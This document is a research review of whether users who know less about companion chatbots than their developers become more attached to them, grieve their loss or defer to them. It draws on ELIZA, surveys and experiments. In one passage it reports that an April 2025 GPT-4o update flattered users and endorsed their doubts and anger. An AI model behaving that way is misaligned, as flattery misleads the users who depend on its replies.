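# How the gap between developers' and users' understanding shapes attachment to companion AI

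## What developers know that users do not

Companion AI is a chatbot or robot that a person uses for an ongoing social or emotional relationship, whether or not its maker sold it for that. Replika and Character.AI are apps made for this purpose. Other people turn a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude into a companion by assigning it a character, supplying it with memories and keeping the relationship going themselves. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) count both kinds as AI companions in *A Life of Its Own*.

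Developers of a companion AI can look up what text the system receives before each reply, what its training rewarded and when the company plans to replace it, while users mostly see the replies. The knowledge gap is this difference in what the two groups know about a system's workings, aims and future. The question is whether people who know less are more likely to become attached to the system, to grieve when it is discontinued and to follow its suggestions.

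Knowledge about a companion AI could change what people believe about it, what they feel towards it, or what they do. A person may be quite sure that a chatbot has no feelings and still hurry home to talk to it. It is easy to mistake evidence about one of these effects for evidence about another.

### How a companion is built

Current companion chatbots start with a language model, which is a very large set of numbers. A program uses these numbers to calculate how likely each possible next word (or, strictly, word fragment) is to follow a given text. Developers set the numbers by running the program on enormous amounts of writing and adjusting them whenever its predictions are off. To produce a reply, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. At this stage, the model can continue a love letter or a tax form, but it has no consistent way of speaking.

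A chatbot's manner comes from further training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses from people and existing models. It then has the model write its own responses, rates them, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The rating combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. How the company weights these signals shapes the model's behaviour.

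Developers also know what is in the system prompt, the instructions that they place in front of every conversation and that users normally do not see. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, give an example from Lita, a companion that they built and ran for about a month among nine colleagues on the workplace chat service Slack. Lita's instructions described a casual character of roughly upper-primary-school age, limited replies to one or two sentences and prohibited poetic expression.

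Chatting does not ordinarily change the model's numbers, so separate software has to keep notes and insert some of them into the text before each reply. Lita's software kept the last 20 turns of conversation, up to 100 facts about each user, a few observations of the user's habits, and up to 50 first-person notes about Lita itself. It used only the highest-ranked observations and first-person notes for each reply. The design of these notes seems to affect how caring a companion appears. In *ZifaMem*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) organised past dialogue into session summaries, memories of particular episodes and a profile of the user. Across four underlying models, this raised scores for emotional intelligence by 11.4% compared with supplying the whole raw history. However, another language model did the scoring, and the test came from the company that makes the memory system.

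All these parts together produce the persona, the stable character that a user meets. A developer can change any of them separately.

| What the developer changes | What the user may notice |
|---|---|
| The underlying model | Nearly anything: ability, vocabulary, humour, even with the same instructions and memories |
| The further training | How warm, agreeable or cautious the replies are |
| The hidden instructions | A new role, tone or set of rules, without any retraining |
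| The stored memories, or the rules for selecting them | What the companion can refer back to, and how it describes the user |
| Timers and messaging code | When the companion writes first, and how often |

Two of these changes came within days of each other in April 2025. On a Friday, OpenAI finished releasing an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. Late on Sunday, the company edited the model's hidden instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday, it began restoring the earlier version, which took around 24 hours. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. People who talked to ChatGPT throughout that week saw the same product name and could only guess why its manner kept changing.

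### Two kinds of knowledge and one greeting

Developers have two kinds of knowledge that users lack. Mechanism knowledge covers how the system produces its output, for example by predicting the next word. Product knowledge covers what the company tunes the system for, what it measures, and when it will change or end the service.

Suppose a user opens a companion app after four days away, types a greeting and gets the reply "I missed you". A developer who understands how the model works can explain that it received a long text containing hidden instructions, some stored notes, perhaps the date of the last message, and the new greeting. The model then calculated likely continuations of that text, and "I missed you" is a likely one because people in stories and letters often write such words after an absence. The model made no calculation about this user during the four days, unless a timer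 had started it.

Product knowledge covers other facts about the same three-word greeting. The developer would know whether the companion's instructions ask for such greetings, whether the company had compared this one with a less warm one and which brought more people back, and whether the version that produced it is already scheduled to be shut down. The user knows only what the greeting said and that they had been away.

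Some companions do contain code for periods when the user is away. Feng and colleagues read the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects, four of them complete companion systems. In one, Miru, the instructions describe a user's silence as a possible sign of restraint and a long absence as a possible sign of coldness, and they treat a long silence as a reason to send a light greeting. In another, pulse, a timer starts the model while the user is away and gives it the options of exploring, creating, making contact or resting. Even when the output is "rest", the software saves a short note about the interval and supplies it to the model at later wake-ups. A pulse companion could therefore mention its quiet afternoon and have a record to support the remark, although the record would be of a scheduled program run. The researchers did not run the code, and they excluded commercial systems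 whose code is not public, so their findings do not show how common such designs are in the apps most people use.

A person can have one kind of knowledge without the other. A computer science student may understand next-word prediction thoroughly but have no idea what a given company measures. Someone who has used a companion app for several years, been through a few updates and read the forums may know a good deal about the company's practices and almost nothing about language models.

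Developers know the training process far better than they know the computations inside the model. They chose the data, the ratings and the instructions, but training set the model's billions of numbers, and nobody can simply read those numbers to learn why the model gave one reply rather than another. Developers can therefore misjudge how a model will behave, as the April 2025 episode shows. OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI's early assessment afterwards was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more flattering. One of them was an added training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

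Developers can be wrong even about their own ordinary code. Lita's software was meant to compare each new observation about a user with older ones and strengthen an entry when the two matched. The comparison split sentences at the spaces between words, but Lita's notes were in Japanese, which does not put spaces there, so the strengthening step never ran for its notes on users or on itself. Ikeda and Ishikawa discovered this in an audit months after the trial had ended. The nine users could not see the fault. They rated the statement that Lita understood their interests at the midpoint of the scale, while the store behind that impression had discarded 73.6% of its observations. They rated Lita's recall of earlier conversations higher, and that part of the memory did work. The developers' advantage is therefore most certain in product knowledge, since a company can hardly be ignorant of its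 own targets and closing dates.

### Attachment, grief and deference

Attachment is an emotional bond, and psychologists recognise it by four markers that they first worked out for infants and their caregivers. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, which summarises a 2026 working paper by the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas, applies all four to companion AI:

- Proximity maintenance: the person wants to stay close to the other, physically or psychologically. In a study of 14 Replika users, people had built the app into their lunch breaks and their routine before bed.
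- Safe haven: the person turns to the other for comfort under stress.
- Secure base: the bond gives the person enough security to get on with the rest of life.
- Separation distress: the person suffers when the other is lost or unavailable.

Heavy use alone does not meet this definition, since people also use calendars every day. Attachment in this sense also differs from attachment style, a trait that a person carries from one relationship to the next. *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this trait in 168 young adults with questions about romantic partners, such as whether they worry about being abandoned. A high score on these questions does not show that a person has bonded with a chatbot.

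Discontinuation is the withdrawal of a companion, or a change large enough that users say it is gone. Grief at discontinuation is the sorrow and longing that follow. Users feel this grief when they believe the loss is lasting, whereas even an hour's outage can cause separation distress. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) cites research on "withdrawal-like symptoms" after companion services shut down. That phrase comes from addiction research, and craving a service may not be the same condition as mourning someone, though a questionnaire may pick up both. Harm can also occur while a service is still running. De Freitas lists abrupt app updates among the things that can make a secure attachment dysfunctional.

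Deference means changing one's judgment or action to fit the system's output. It can occur without an emotional bond, as when a driver follows a navigation system into a traffic jam, and a devoted user may ignore all of a companion's advice. Deference and emotional bonds may still tend to occur in the same people. Wang and colleagues found that participants with a more anxious attachment style reported more emotional engagement with ChatGPT, more trust in its accuracy and more readiness to adopt its suggestions. They measured adoption by self-report and only in mild cases, such as changing one's writing style, so their finding doesn't cover stronger forms of deference.

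Many explanations of how knowledge might affect these outcomes hold that it changes what users believe about the system. Two terms describe these beliefs. Anthropomorphism means ascribing human traits, motives or feelings to something that is not human, and mind attribution is the part of it that concerns mental capacities. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that researchers often divide these capacities into agency, which covers planning and self-control, and experience, which covers pain, pleasure and consciousness. A user can credit a chatbot with a lot of agency and no experience. Showing that ignorance increases attachment by changing beliefs requires separate evidence that people who know less attribute more mind to the system, and that attributing more mind makes them more attached.

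### Measuring what people know

Few studies measure the knowledge gap directly. Most measure AI literacy, a person's general knowledge of AI, either objectively or subjectively. In objective tests, researchers count participants' correct answers to factual questions, such as whether a chatbot looks up each reply in a store of checked facts. In subjective measures, participants rate their own knowledge, usually by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I understand how AI systems work".

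People's ratings of their own understanding can differ from what they actually understand for several reasons. People need some understanding of AI to judge how well they understand it, and someone who has never heard of training data cannot notice that he knows nothing about it. People also compare themselves with those around them, so an engineer among engineers may rate herself lower than a teenager who is the family's expert. Familiarity is probably the biggest problem for research on companions. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours each day becomes fluent in using it, which feels like understanding it. If such users rate themselves highly and are also the most attached, a study that relies on those ratings could report that literacy goes together with attachment when it has measured time spent with the app.

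Tests are weak in a different way because they mostly cover general facts about AI. At best, they are fair measures of mechanism knowledge. A Replika user could get a perfect score without knowing what Replika's maker optimises for or when the next update is due.

### ELIZA

The gap between what developers and users understand is about as old as the chatbot. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that held typed conversations in English, and he described how it worked in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966). The program scanned each sentence for keywords and gave precedence to the highest-ranked one. It then tried that keyword's templates until one fitted, split the sentence into pieces, and combined some of them with a stock phrase. From "It seems that you hate me" it kept the words between "you" and "me", swapped the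 pronouns, and printed "What makes you think I hate you", all without using the meaning of "hate". When it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

ELIZA was a general program, and what people remember as ELIZA was a script for it called DOCTOR. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), who found the original code in the MIT archives in 2021, stress that DOCTOR was only one of several scripts. It imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients mainly by turning their own statements back to them. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) recounts that Weizenbaum chose this role because he needed a setting in which the program's ignorance would not spoil the illusion of understanding. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum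 pointed out that the speaker supplies this assumption, and that it preserves the speaker's sense of being heard whether or not it is true.

Joseph Weizenbaum predicted at the start of his paper on ELIZA that once someone explains a program in plain enough language, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer comes to see it as a curiosity rather than as something intelligent. He hoped that his own explanation would have this effect on ELIZA.

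A year later, Weizenbaum (1967) published a contrary anecdote in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*. He wrote that his secretary had watched him work on the program over a long period and then asked to try it. She knew she was talking to a machine, but after a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* adds that other users' sense of intimacy persisted even after Weizenbaum explained how the program worked, but this is a later retelling and gives no numbers.

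Writers have relied on this story more than it warrants. It concerns one person and offers no comparison with anyone less informed. She had watched the work, but that tells us little about how well she understood the templates. Her request for privacy does not show that she believed the machine understood her, since she may just not have wanted her employer to read what she typed. DOCTOR's users were also told to imagine a problem and pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist, so some of their involvement was part of the exercise. Berry and Ciston (2024) found that later writers had often merged the secretary with the "young lady" of Weizenbaum's sample dialogue, and that archive versions of this dialogue differ from the printed one, though they accept that the secretary used the program.

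Weizenbaum became more concerned over time. In 1967 he took the anecdote as a sign of how well DOCTOR kept up an illusion of understanding, but objected that it did so by hiding its failures to understand. He wanted later versions to make those failures plain, which was an early argument for disclosure (the information that a provider gives users about a system). In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Researchers now call it the ELIZA effect when people read more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify.

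ELIZA's replies deteriorated quickly when a user stopped playing the patient, so users learned something about how it worked from the conversation, even if they had not read the paper. Freire and colleagues report an argument by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA but not with current language models. If that is right, conversations with today's companions do much less to correct users' impressions, and what users know from elsewhere could matter more.

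Weizenbaum's prediction was about admiration for a program. Applied to relationships with one, it gives three hypotheses: people who know less about a companion become more attached to it, as measured by the four markers; they grieve more when it is discontinued; and they defer to it more in what they conclude or do. Any of these could hold for mechanism knowledge but not for product knowledge, or the reverse. A correlation would not be enough to establish them, because loneliness or age might affect both what people know and how they bond, and because attachment gives users a reason to read about the system.

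## Whether knowing the mechanism changes belief in a mind

If ignorance increases attachment by leading people to see a mind in a companion, people who know more about how chatbots work should attribute less mind to them. Researchers can test this without asking anyone about attachment. Some have compared AI experts with the public, or frequent chatbot users with occasional ones. Others have shown people how language models work and then asked about their beliefs. These experiments are better evidence because experts differ from the public in many ways besides their knowledge of AI.

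### Where knowledge enters the theory of anthropomorphism

Later research on robots and chatbots still draws on a theory that Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) set out in *On seeing human*. They wanted to explain why people anthropomorphise some things and not others, and why some people do it more. Epley and colleagues predict more anthropomorphism under three conditions:

- Knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to fit the thing in question.
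- The person wants to understand the thing and predict what it will do.
- The person lacks social connection with other people.

People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they tend to start from that knowledge when they try to understand other things. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an article on Epley's research, describes this step as automatic and notes that a human feature such as eyes or a voice can trigger it. A companion chatbot has many such features, including a name, a first-person voice and a memory for birthdays. In *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, Waytz later traced the wish to predict back to a general need to understand and control one's surroundings.

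Knowing how a chatbot works could weaken two of these causes of anthropomorphism. Someone who has learned about next-word prediction can use it to interpret the message "I missed you", instead of relying only on what they know about people. The knowledge could also satisfy their wish to understand the chatbot, so that they no longer need to suppose it has a mind. But it has no obvious effect on loneliness, so on this theory a lonely engineer might still anthropomorphise a chatbot that she could have built herself.

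Knowing how a model works may not satisfy a user's wish to predict it. A user who knows that the model picks likely next words cannot work out from this what it will write about her bad day at work, but she can guess fairly well if she thinks of it as a kind friend who wants to cheer her up. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* similarly observes that a person can predict ChatGPT's answers by treating it as a helpful and honest assistant with beliefs and goals. Mental terms may therefore remain useful in everyday life even after a user learns how the system works.

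The theory therefore gives a reason to expect that knowing the mechanism changes belief, but the effect may be small. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) states that users who understand chatbots as statistical language models respond differently from users who treat them as conscious. The study it cites for this dates from 2008, long before chatbots of this kind existed.

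### What AI researchers and the public believe

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues put the same questions to 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and to a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) is, to their knowledge, the first published comparison of the public with AI researchers in general. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and feels, for example, pleasure or pain. This definition covers the "experience" half of mind attribution but not agency.

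Some respondents gave a probability for each of several dates, and others gave the year by which a certain probability would be reached. The table shows the median probabilities and the answers to a separate question about whether such a system will ever exist.

| Median probability that an AI system with subjective experience exists | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
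| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

Both groups thought it very unlikely that such a system already existed. A minority in each group gave large figures, which raised the averages above the medians, to 12.5% for researchers and 16.3% for the public. These averages differ by less than four percentage points, while the standard deviation within each group was more than 22 points. When Dreksler and colleagues combined each person's answers into a forecast, the median forecasts of the two groups did not differ significantly.

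Researchers and the public did differ clearly on how likely it was that AI would never have experiences. Researchers gave this an average probability of 28.7%, against 37.1% among the public, so the people who knew more about building AI were less ready to rule such experiences out. This does not fit well with Weizenbaum's expectation that an explained program loses its magic, although he was writing about a particular program and these questions were about any AI system, present or future.

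The comparison has other limits as a test of whether knowing the mechanism changes belief. A researcher who works on image recognition may know little about chatbots. People who already think machines could have minds may also be more drawn to AI research. If so, technical study could have lowered researchers' estimates to the same level as the public's.

Expertise may change what people count as evidence of a mind even where it hardly changes their overall estimate. In another part of the survey, Dreksler and colleagues asked whether AI could reach human-level performance on various tasks without having subjective experience. Most of the public thought that an AI would need it to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task for which most researchers thought so. This difference may matter more for companion AI than the forecasts do. Someone who believes that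 only a being with feelings could work as a therapist has a reason to infer feelings from one good conversation, and a researcher reading the same conversation would see no such reason.

Interviews also suggest that AI experts and the public see AI similarly. In *Reflection of Its Creators*, Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues interviewed 25 members of the US public and 20 AI experts, who described similar perceptions of AI in slightly different terms.

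### A study in which knowledge predicted less anthropomorphism

Research on LaMDA, a Google language model, further supports the knowledge-gap explanation. *Beyond Disposition*, a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, covers 307 members of the general public and 130 AI experts. The experts scored higher on AI knowledge (2.90 against 1.74) and lower on anthropomorphism of LaMDA (2.72 against 3.14). In a statistical model that also included personality, more AI knowledge predicted less anthropomorphism.

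The researchers also measured loneliness, enjoyment of thinking and preference for structure, and found that none was significantly related to anthropomorphism. This counts against the prediction by Epley and colleagues that people who lack company anthropomorphise more. It is also relevant to the worry that loneliness explains both ignorance and attachment, since knowledge, unlike loneliness, was related to anthropomorphism in these samples.

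The strength of the relationship is harder to judge. OwnYourAI does not give the range of the scales, so a gap of 0.42 between experts and the public could be modest or substantial. The summary also does not specify whether "AI knowledge" was tested or self-rated. The researchers did not change what anyone knew, so the relationship may exist because people who naturally see a mind in a chatbot are less interested in learning how it works.

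The results need not contradict the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, because anthropomorphism is broader than subjective experience. A person may stop crediting a chatbot with motives and desires while remaining as unsure as before about whether any machine could feel pain. In the LaMDA study, belief also did not consistently predict willingness to use the model. Experts anthropomorphised LaMDA less than the public did, yet were more willing to use it (4.10 against 3.26). Members of the public who anthropomorphised it more also wanted to use it more, but this relationship did not appear among experts.

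LaMDA was also the model in the best-known case of an insider who came to believe in a chatbot's mind. Blake Lemoine, a Google software engineer whose work included chatting with LaMDA to detect discriminatory speech, said publicly in 2022 that it was sentient, which Google denied. According to Reinecke, in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, he became more convinced the more he chatted with it. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review, uses the case to show that technical expertise does not prevent people from mistaking fluent talk about feelings for consciousness. A single case can show that this happens, but it is little evidence of how often. Lemoine also knew more about software than most people and had spent far more time talking to the model, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two.

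### Frequent users attribute more consciousness

People who use chatbots more seem to attribute more of a mind to them. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 US residents and found that most were willing to attribute some possibility of consciousness to a language model. These attributions increased with how often people used tools such as ChatGPT.

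The majority is less striking than it sounds, because it includes anyone who saw even "some possibility." The typical member of the public in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, who put the probability at 5%, would be included. People give much lower answers when researchers ask how much a chatbot can feel. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities and gave ChatGPT no more capacity for pleasure and pain than a rock. It is also not entirely clear what people meant by their answers. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports the researchers' caution that people outside the field do not understand conscious experience as a neuroscientist or psychologist would.

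The link with frequency of use is more informative about the knowledge gap. Frequent users attributed more mind to chatbots, but they should have attributed less if use taught people how chatbots work and that knowledge lowered mind attribution. Either use teaches people little about the mechanism, or it does, but something else about frequent conversation outweighs the effect of that knowledge. The result also makes self-rated AI literacy a risky measure here, because such ratings may partly reflect time spent with chatbots.

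A survey taken at one point in time cannot show whether talking to a chatbot every day gradually persuades people that it has experiences, or whether people who already sense a mind in it come back more often. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, lists changes in the same people over time as one topic for future research.

### Experiments with videos, training and wording

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of a lesson on how language models work. In November 2024 they recruited US adults without specialised knowledge of AI or computer science, and they kept data from 470 of them. Participants were randomly assigned to four groups of nearly equal size. The first group watched a video that presented language models as machines and explained how they generate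 text. The second watched one that presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third watched one that presented them as possible social companions with agency and intentions. The fourth watched no video.

Each video lasted less than five minutes. All three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and short explanation of how language models learn from data. Afterwards, every participant rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. The researchers used the pattern of answers to sort the capacities into cognitive, emotional and physiological ones.

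| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | Other three groups together |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised mind attribution. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard. The machine video did not lower mind attribution. People who watched no video averaged 2.44, and the machine and tool groups together averaged about 2.38, as calculated from the published averages. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation between two groups, so a small reduction could have gone unnoticed. The companion video raised mind attribution again in a second experiment nine months later, which was mainly about reliance on a chatbot's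 answers.

The videos shared an explanation of how a language model learns from data, yet viewers of the companion video still attributed more mind to the model than people who had heard nothing. Knowing a little about the mechanism did not visibly protect them from the effect of being told that the system was a potential companion.

The machine video did make its viewers feel more positive about language models than people who had watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48 on a 7-point scale), and more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted. Viewers of the three videos, taken together, were also more confident in their ratings of mental capacities than the no-video group, although the ratings themselves did not differ on average. A short lesson on the mechanism can therefore make people warmer towards the technology without changing how much mind they see in it. Liking language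 models in general is very different from being attached to one companion, but this result is a reason not to assume that explaining a system will make people colder towards it.

A lesson can also fail because people do not take it in. Chen and colleagues made viewers stay on each page for the length of the video and write down one thing they had learned, but their attention check covered the questionnaire, not the content of the videos. Measuring what people learn from training can show whether they failed to absorb a lesson or absorbed it without changing their view. Markus, Pfister and colleagues (2024) took this approach with voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, having observed that users often have only a superficial understanding of the AI inside these products. *Effects of AI understanding-training on AI literacy, usage, self-determined interactions, and anthropomorphization* treats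 literacy, anthropomorphism and use of the assistants as separate outcomes of the training, which helps keep a rise in test scores from being mistaken for a change in beliefs.

Describing a system in less human language is a milder step than explaining how it works. Critics of phrases such as "the model thinks" often assume that this wording leads readers to overestimate AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 718 US readers in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Each participant read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, in an anthropomorphic or a plain version that gave the same facts. For example, the anthropomorphic version said that nobody fully understands how the models think and make decisions, while the plain version referred to the mechanisms behind them.

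Before and after the reading, the researchers asked for opinions on subjects including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. On 12 of 13 measures, the results favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference, and the remaining measure was inconclusive. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they rated AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading session was long enough to change some opinions.

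None of these 13 measures assessed mind attribution. The closest measure Hou and colleagues used was a writing task in which participants described a picture of a person talking to a chatbot. Participants who read the anthropomorphic articles on language models did not use more human terms than those who read the plain ones. The data were about 18 times more probable if the wording had no effect than if it had one.

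Together, the two experiments suggest that a message's claims influence people more than its vocabulary does. Chen and colleagues' companion video included the claim that language models could be social partners, whereas Hou and colleagues kept the facts fixed and changed only the wording. The two teams measured different things, so this is only a plausible interpretation.

### Why a lesson may leave belief where it was

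Many people may have had little belief in an AI's mind to begin with. Across all four groups in Chen and colleagues' experiment, ratings of emotional capacities averaged 1.75 and physiological ones 1.12 on a scale that starts at 1. When nearly everyone already gives the lowest answer, a lesson can't lower the average much further, which statisticians call a floor effect. The people who rated ChatGPT the same as a rock were also at the floor.

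This cannot be the whole explanation, because ratings of cognitive capacities averaged 4.60 and could have fallen much further. But it is less clear that learning how a language model works should lower these ratings, since a high one is not necessarily a mistake. The cognitive items included doing computations and remembering things. Someone who has just learned the mechanism has good reason to agree that the model does computations, and may agree that it remembers things if she counts stored notes as memory.

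The participants were also drawn from the general public, not specifically from companion users. Regular companion users may start with a much stronger belief in the AI's mind, as Colombatto and Fleming's result for frequent users suggests. A lesson about the mechanism would then have more room to reduce that belief, but users' memories of the companion's apparent kindness could make the lesson less persuasive. The results for the general public therefore do not show whether the lesson would affect companion users more or less.

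The machine video may have had no effect because it mostly repeated what people already thought, while the companion video introduced something new. The no-video group's ratings were close to those of the machine and tool groups, as one would expect if ordinary American adults in late 2024 already thought of a language model as a kind of machine. The video's length alone does not explain the result, since five minutes were enough for the companion video to have an effect.

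Users of a companion app keep encountering reasons to see a mind as they chat. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which a chatbot's reflections on its own thinking and its expressions of emotion did more to make it seem conscious than its apparent knowledge. Both are common in companion chat. The survey also found that the same cue could make a chatbot seem more conscious to some respondents and less conscious to others. People may therefore also differ in how they respond to an explanation of how the chatbot works, and an unchanged average belief in a mind could conceal some people who became more sceptical and others who became more impressed.

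Questionnaire answers may also reflect how people talk about a machine rather than what they believe about it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can predict a chess computer's moves by treating it as if it wanted to win, and that this works equally well whether or not they think it really wants to. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, applies this distinction to robots, separating the use of mental terms from the belief that a robot's mental states exist. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users consistently ascribed beliefs and goals to systems they acknowledged had none. A participant who gives "having intentions" a 4 may therefore mean that it is a useful description. Learning how the system works could change her belief about whether it has intentions without changing her rating, because the description would be just as useful.

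Even a perfect understanding of how a chatbot works does not by itself settle whether it has a mind. A neuroscientist can describe a brain as cells passing signals to each other, and nobody concludes from this that people have no feelings. To get from "it predicts the next word" to "it has no experiences", a person needs a further premise about what experience requires. *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, for example, compares how text generators of LaMDA's type work with existing criteria for consciousness and rejects the idea that LaMDA is conscious. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out an argument in the other direction, before raising complications for it. People successfully predict each other's behaviour by talking of beliefs and desires, which some philosophers take as evidence that beliefs and desires are real. If the same talk also predicts a chatbot's behaviour, there is some reason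 to say that the chatbot has something similar. Both sides can accept the same account of how the model produces text, which makes it less surprising that AI researchers, who know this account well, gave such varied answers to Dreksler and colleagues.

Knowing how a companion works can weaken some kinds of evidence that it has a mind. A model trained on human writing will produce sentences about loneliness whether or not it has ever been lonely, so someone who understands the training has a good reason to give little weight to its statements about its own feelings. Knowing the mechanism can also refute particular beliefs. A user who reads "I missed you" may imagine that the companion was waiting for her, and if no timer started the model while she was away, that belief is false. None of the 40 capacities in Chen and colleagues' questionnaire concerns what a companion does while its user is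 away, so a person could stop believing that the companion had been waiting without changing any of their ratings.

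## Whether chatbot users who know less become more attached

Hardly any published studies directly test the first hypothesis, that users who know less become more attached. To do so, researchers could quiz companion users on how their chatbot works and what its maker plans for it, measure their attachment, and check whether those with low scores are more attached. Better still, they could teach some of the users about the chatbot and compare their attachment with that of the others a few months later. The most careful work on knowledge did not measure attachment, and researchers who study relationships with chatbots usually ask users to rate their own knowledge or do not ask about it.

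### Low AI literacy and willingness to use AI

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, asked whether people who know less about AI are more willing to use it. In polls of four groups, between 64% and 74% predicted the opposite, that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives the researchers asked at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who know more about AI.

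To measure AI literacy objectively, Tully and colleagues wrote a 25-question multiple-choice test on where companies use AI, how it works, how to use it well and how governments regulate it. For some studies they used a different test, with questions written by two chatbots on 17 competencies from an earlier academic list.

In each of the five studies below, people with lower scores were more willing to use AI. The last column is calculated from the published test statistics.

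| Participants | Measure of willingness | Change per extra correct answer | Share of the variation that literacy accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Would use a chatbot for written assignments (1 to 5) | −0.05 | 5% |
| 401 online workers | Had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1 to 5) | −0.09 | 8% |
| 1,006 US adults, nationally representative | Would prefer an AI to a person for five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.10 | 10% |
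| 1,000 online participants | Had a favourable view of AI products (1 to 7) | −0.04 | 0.5% |
| 1,099 online workers | Would prefer an AI to a person for 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.05 | 4% |

In the representative sample, a person with ten more correct answers than another would score about one point lower on the seven-point scale. That is a noticeable difference, but literacy explained at most 10% of the variation in any of these samples. The researchers also compared 27 countries. The share of people who viewed AI products favourably was about six percentage points lower for each doubling of a country's AI talent score, or about four points lower after adjusting for human development. However, a pattern across countries may not hold among the people within them.

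Tully and colleagues explain the link through magic and awe. When an AI writes a funny story, a reader who knows little about AI may assume that this takes a sense of humour and have no idea how a machine could have one. The AI then seems magical, and the awe this inspires makes it more appealing. A reader who knows that a model can pick up the patterns of jokes from its training data has less reason to be amazed.

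To check this, the researchers asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and people with lower literacy scores agreed more. The 1,000 online participants also answered questions about awe, including whether thinking about AI gave them goosebumps, and lower scorers reported more of it. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things a third accounts for. In the representative sample, perceptions of magic accounted for 10% to 30% of the link between literacy and willingness. Among the online participants, a path from perceptions of magic to awe could account for the whole link, but that link was tiny.

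Among the online participants, lower scorers rated AI as less capable than higher scorers did and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. Their greater willingness to use it is therefore hard to attribute to overestimating how well it works.

If people who know less about AI prefer it because it seems magical, the link should disappear for tasks that nobody finds magical. Tully and colleagues tested this with 1,006 members of a consumer panel and ten pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair came from the same field, but only one seemed to need distinctly human qualities. In news reporting, for example, the tasks were writing an opinionated editorial and checking facts. Each participant saw only one type of task. For tasks that seemed to need human qualities, each extra correct answer on the AI literacy test lowered the preference for AI by 0.12 points. For the other tasks the link reversed,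 and each one raised the preference by 0.08 points. These results are close to Weizenbaum's prediction that a program's magic would crumble once someone explained it.

People can be willing to use AI without being attached to it. Someone may prefer that an AI write an editorial, for example, and feel nothing for the AI. Tully and colleagues did not ask whether people sought closeness to a chatbot, turned to it for comfort or missed it. They did ask about awe, which is a feeling, but only about awe of AI in general, and people can be in awe of something, such as a thunderstorm, without forming a bond with it.

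The reversal is still relevant to companions, because listening to someone's troubles seems to need human qualities much more than fact-checking does. People with low AI literacy may therefore be readier to try a companion, but that would not show that they become more attached than other users. The researchers also measured literacy without changing it, so some other difference between high and low scorers could explain the link. Among the 401 online workers, the link remained after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge, readiness to adopt technology and desire for autonomy.

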